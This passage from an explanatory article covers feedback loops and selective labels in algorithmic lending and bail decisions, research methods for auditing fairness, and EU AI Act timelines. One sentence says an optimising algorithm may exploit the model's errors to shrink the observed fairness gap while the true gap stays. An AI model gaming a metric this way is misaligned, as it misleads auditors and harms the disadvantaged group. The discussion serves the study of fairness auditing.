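| Outcomes of randomly chosen cases | Whether the model's estimate for the group is still right | Small changes, and almost everything about small groups |
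| Condition in later years (credit scores, incomes, number still applying) | Whether the decisions or their terms harm the group | Whether the lender or something else caused the change |

A group's selection rate can stay steady even when something is wrong. The lender in the first section refused everyone in group B in every round, so B's rate stayed at zero. A falling rate may be harmless if the group's applicants have become riskier.

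The most direct sign of a feedback loop is a difference between the model's prediction for a group and the actual outcomes of randomly selected cases from that group. The model predicted that 70% of group B would repay, but about 90% would have repaid loans granted at random. If such a difference stays the same for years, retraining is repeating an old error. If it grows, the loop may be amplifying the error. The random loans have to be on ordinary terms, because at the very high interest rate in that example, only 75% of group B could repay, and the model's prediction would have looked right.

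### Why figures from approved applicants mislead

Equality of opportunity is a common measure of fairness. In lending, it means that the same share of good applicants (those who would repay) gets a loan in each group. A lender that calculates this share from its loan book will always get 100%, because every good applicant in the loan book has a loan. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that the gap between groups, measured on accepted people alone, is always zero. A lender could refuse nine in ten good applicants from one group and none from the other, and the measured gap would still be zero.

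Repayment rates among borrowers who received loans are also an unreliable way to compare the share of each group who would repay. A lender that picks equally safe borrowers from both groups will see equal repayment, even if the groups as a whole differ greatly.

The obvious repair is to have a model predict what the refused applicants would have done, and to combine its predictions with the known outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how the model's errors distort the result. For the gap in the share of people who would repay,

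observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the model's average error on the group's refused applicants, which is negative if the model is too pessimistic. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark the two groups.

Suppose 70% of each group would repay. The lender refuses 60% of group 1, and its model's estimate of the repayment rate among those refused applicants is 10 percentage points too low. The model makes no error for group 0.

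| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 400 | 700 |
| Approved and repaid | 340 | 560 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 360 | 140 |
| Refused but would have repaid, according to the model | 300 | 140 |
| Share who would repay: true | 70% | 70% |
| Share who would repay: observed | 64% | 70% |
| Share of good applicants approved: true | 48.6% | 80% |
| Share of good applicants approved: observed | 53.1% | 80% |

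The formula gives 0.6 × (−10) = −6 points, so group 1 appears less creditworthy although no difference exists. The same error also makes the lender look fairer than it is, because missing 60 good applicants among the people refused reduces the observed gap in equality of opportunity from 31.4 points to 26.9. An algorithm that tries to minimise the observed gap may learn to exploit such errors and leave the true gap unchanged.

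The paper gives conditions that rule this out. The true gap in repayment stays within 5 points if the observed gap and the distortion from the model's errors each stay within 2.5 points. If the model makes no error for group 0, its error for another group can be about 4 points when the lender refuses 60% of that group, or 25 points when the lender refuses 10%. A lender with poor predictions for a group can therefore meet the condition by refusing fewer of its members.

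A lender cannot directly observe the model's error on applicants it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues use inverse probability weighting to estimate an upper limit on that error from people whom earlier policies accepted. The limit is tighter when the lender has more records and when the people it accepts resemble those it refuses.

### A method that learns under these limits

Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into SELLF, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Its reward for good decisions shrinks when the observed gap exceeds half the permitted one. A further penalty for large weights makes the algorithm explore, because the weights become large when the policy almost never accepts some kind of person.

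They tested it in three simulated settings, each with its own measure of fairness:

- **Lending.** Applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. Repaying a loan raises the score by one, defaulting lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The measure was equality of opportunity.
- **Bail.** The defendants came from COMPAS, a much-used American dataset on reoffending. A released person who reoffends gains a prior offence. The measure was the gap in the share of correct decisions.
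- **School admission.** Students came from data on ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. A place on a preparatory course, or a pass, improves a student's chance of passing next time, while the chance also declines with age. The measure was the gap in the share of students able to pass.

Each program started with 1,000 units of money and aimed for a gap of at most 5 points.

| Method | Lending: gap / money | Bail: gap / money | School: gap / money |
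|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 38 / 1,625 | 9 / 999 | 15 / 1,220 |
| Three methods that measured fairness on accepted people | 30–41 / 1,627–1,630 | 6–13 / 758–1,000 | 14–18 / 1,162–1,211 |
| A fairness method told everyone's outcome | 5 / 1,157 | 8 / 920 | 12 / 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 / 1,246 | 5 / 991 | 12 / 1,132 |

In lending, the three methods that used data only on accepted applicants did about as badly as the one that ignored fairness, as the proof predicts. SELLF nearly closed the gap, leaving 5 points according to the paper's text or 3 according to its table. But its profit was only 246 units, about 60% less than the reward-only program's 625, and a commercial lender would want a reason to accept that loss.

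The other results are less impressive. In the bail setting, a wrong release cost nine times what a right one earned, and no method made money. One program finished with exactly 1,000 in every run, which suggests that it released nobody. In the school setting, SELLF reduced the gap only from 15 points to 12, and no method met the target.

SELLF's guarantees require positivity, meaning that every applicant has some chance of acceptance, so the researchers also tested a version that refused anyone whose chance was below 25%. This version still kept the gap to 5 points in lending and 2 on bail, which is encouraging for organisations that cannot explore everywhere. But each program trained on 500,000 simulated steps, and no lender could experiment on that scale with real applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues leave learning from old records for later work.

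### What can be concluded when outcomes stay missing

Without a model or random loans, the lender can only put upper and lower bounds on a group's repayment rate. In group 1 above, 340 people repaid and the lender doesn't know whether the 600 it refused would have, so the group's true repayment rate lies somewhere between 34% and 94%. The width of that range always equals the refusal rate.

Limits this wide are still enough to answer some questions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, test whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. Wherever an outcome is missing, they assume that the existing algorithm's decision would have been right. An alternative that still does better under this assumption would do better whatever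 the missing outcomes were.

Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for every defendant of a certain kind. Judges have released 80 of 100 such defendants, and 60 of those turned up in court. The assumption most favourable to the algorithm is that all 20 who stayed in jail would have missed court. Jailing everyone would then be wrong 60 times and releasing everyone 40 times, so release avoids at least 20 errors per 100 defendants. If the judges had released only 60, of whom 45 turned up, the same assumption would give 45 errors for jail and 55 for release, and we could not tell from the records which was better.

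Liu and colleagues prove that when an algorithm fails this test, one specific alternative beats it under every possible set of missing outcomes, and they calculate the smallest improvement it guarantees. The result covers gaps in selection rates but not gaps in error rates, which depend on the missing outcomes. It also requires that people of every kind have sometimes been released, with some turning up and some not, so it would not help a lender that has never approved a certain kind of applicant. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not yet include applications to real data.

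### How many people it takes

Random cases fill in the missing outcomes, but small groups supply few of them. Suppose 10% of one group and 15% of another would default. The number of people needed per group to detect this is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The formula gives 683, and a slightly more exact version gives about 685. Detecting a difference half as large, between 10% and 12.5%, takes about 2,500 people per group.

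These figures are for finding a gap. A feedback loop would produce something closer to a growing gap, and to find that a gap has grown by five points between two years, the lender needs roughly twice as many people per group in each year.

A lender might have 100,000 applicants a year, 7% of them from a minority, and approve a random 1% of all applicants to learn their outcomes. It would get 70 minority cases a year. If 15% of them defaulted, the margin of error on that year's default rate would be more than eight percentage points either way. Collecting 685 cases would take almost ten years. However, the other applicants supply 930 cases a year, and this larger sample partly makes up for the smaller one, so about 345 minority cases would be enough. Collecting those would still take about five years.

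Pooling those five years gives the lender its answer only if little changes during that time. If the gap in default rates widened steadily from zero to ten points, the pooled figure would be about five, half the current gap. Pooling several small minorities has a similar drawback, because good outcomes in one group can hide bad outcomes in another.

Oversampling is faster. If the lender makes random loans to 7.5% of minority applicants and 1% of the rest, it gets 525 minority cases a year, about enough for a comparison within one year. This adds 455 random loans to the original 1,000. The lender can compare the groups directly as long as it chooses at random within each. To calculate figures for all applicants, it has to weight each minority case by about 13 and each other case by 100.

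### Checking continuously without false alarms

A lender monitoring its model will want to check the results repeatedly, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. If the lender tests each quarter's new data with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within three years, even if the model treats the groups identically.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the repeated tests with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with $1. At each step she sees one decision from each group, and her money is multiplied by

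1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the stake she chose beforehand. If both groups have the same approval rate, no choice of stakes gives her an expected profit, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. The lender can therefore look after every decision, and stop and investigate as soon as she has $20.

Say the approval rates are 70% and 50%, and she always stakes a quarter of her money. Her money grows by 25% when only the first group's applicant gets a loan, which happens 35% of the time. It shrinks by 25% when only the second group's applicant gets one, which happens 15% of the time. She will typically reach $20 after about 86 pairs. In the actual method, she adjusts her stake based on earlier results.

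Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on data about credit defaults, census incomes and health insurance, and compared it with an ordinary test repeated on successive batches. Without a correction for repetition, the ordinary test in some cases gave false alarms more than half the time. A corrected version, which halved the permitted risk of a false alarm at each check, was usually slower than betting to detect unfairness. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting still kept false alarms within the limit, while the corrected test sometimes exceeded it. Betting can miss a gap that opens and then closes.

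The method also works if the lender samples some kinds of people more than others, as long as it knows the sampling probabilities, but uneven sampling slows detection. The method cannot make up for a shortage of data. For default rates of 10% and 15%, even a gambler who knew the best stake would need roughly 520 pairs of cases, which would take more than seven years to collect at 70 minority cases a year. To check equality of opportunity, the gambler needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid, so she has to bet on randomly chosen cases.

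### Fair decisions that leave a group worse off

Harm can appear later even when the figures for each round are perfect. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, Lydia Liu and co-authors in 2018 and D'Amour and co-authors in 2020 showed that fairness in each round of decisions does not guarantee fairness in the long run, because people's circumstances change in response to the decisions.

The simulated credit scores above show how this can happen. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 600 have a 90% chance of repaying and 400 have a 20% chance. In group B, 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 20% chance. On average, a loan raises the score of someone with a 90% chance by 0.8 points and lowers the score of someone with a 20% chance by 0.6 points.

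| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Average change in A's scores | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the safe applicants | 600 | 200 | +0.48 | +0.16 |
| Same approval rate in both groups | 600 | 600 | +0.48 | −0.08 |
| Equality of opportunity | 600 | about 780 | +0.48 | −0.19 |

Here the lender meets each fairness rule by lending more to group B without changing its lending to group A. The lender would pass an audit of that round, but group B would start the next round with lower scores and more defaults on record. Approving only the safe applicants does not help group B catch up either, because group A's scores rise three times as fast.

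This argument applies only to fairness rules that push people into loans they can't repay. If group B's extra borrowers had a 70% chance of repaying, each loan would raise their scores by 0.4 points on average. A lender with an 80% cutoff would refuse these people, so a fairness rule would help them at the lender's expense. If a default lowered the score by two points instead of one, a loan would raise the borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying was above 67%.

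A lender therefore needs to follow people after the decision, including those it refused. Most later research on the problem uses reinforcement learning to account for the future effects of decisions, either by limiting the total gap between groups over time or by giving less weight to gaps further in the future. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that these methods assumed the lender knows every applicant's outcome while it learns, a limitation SELLF was meant to address. In their school simulation, the disadvantaged group's chance of passing improved over time under every method, and most under SELLF. A lender or school that tracked only its own selection rates would have missed this improvement.

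### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to keep biased outputs from shaping later inputs as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the technical reason this falls under robustness: a loop changes the data a model receives, so a model that tested well may stop performing as expected.

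The wording clearly fits a model that updates itself in use. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that the developer replaces every year with one trained on the latest records, which is how the invented lender's error persisted. Deman (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* that the Act has a gap on emergent bias, which develops during use, and that its ambiguous wording makes its effectiveness uncertain.

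Article 15 also requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance. A developer could therefore honestly declare a figure that leaves out everyone the system refused.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026:

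| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 15, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems released before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

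The Act separately requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release, according to a written plan. The postponement did not cover this duty, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start only on the later dates, so it is uncertain how much the duty achieves before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 September 2027 as the Commission's deadline for publishing guidance on the monitoring plan.

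The guidance could usefully recommend the four measures at the start of this section, but police systems may be largely exempt. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommends monitoring for systems that keep learning but excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. Patrol records, where runaway feedback loops are most likely, could fall under that exclusion.

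### Groups that nobody records

All these measures require the organisation to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations have no record of race, ethnicity or disability. European privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let developers and users of AI systems process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", that is, in a feedback loop. But the article doesn't oblige organisations that use AI systems to look for bias, and it permits the use of sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

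It also requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. This protects people's privacy but makes monitoring harder, since a lender that deletes its records of ethnicity after one correction cannot use them to check whether the gap returns three years later. The lender could keep the totals for each group and collect fresh data for each check, but it could not then follow the same people over time.

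When group membership isn't recorded, researchers sometimes estimate it. Researchers studying American tax audits, for example, used names and neighbourhoods. Errors in these estimates usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of one group and 50% of another, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. The refusal rates will look like 34% and 46%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Detecting the smaller gap requires data on nearly three times as many people.

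If the lender knows how often the estimates are wrong, it can correct for the errors, but only if the people it misclassifies are treated the same as the rest of their group. That is doubtful when both the estimates and the model rely on addresses. Members of a minority who live in mostly white neighbourhoods may be both harder to identify and more likely to get a loan, so those the lender correctly identifies would have a higher refusal rate than the minority as a whole. The lender could measure these errors by asking a random sample of applicants how they identify themselves, but this would be another small sample, and some people would decline to answer.
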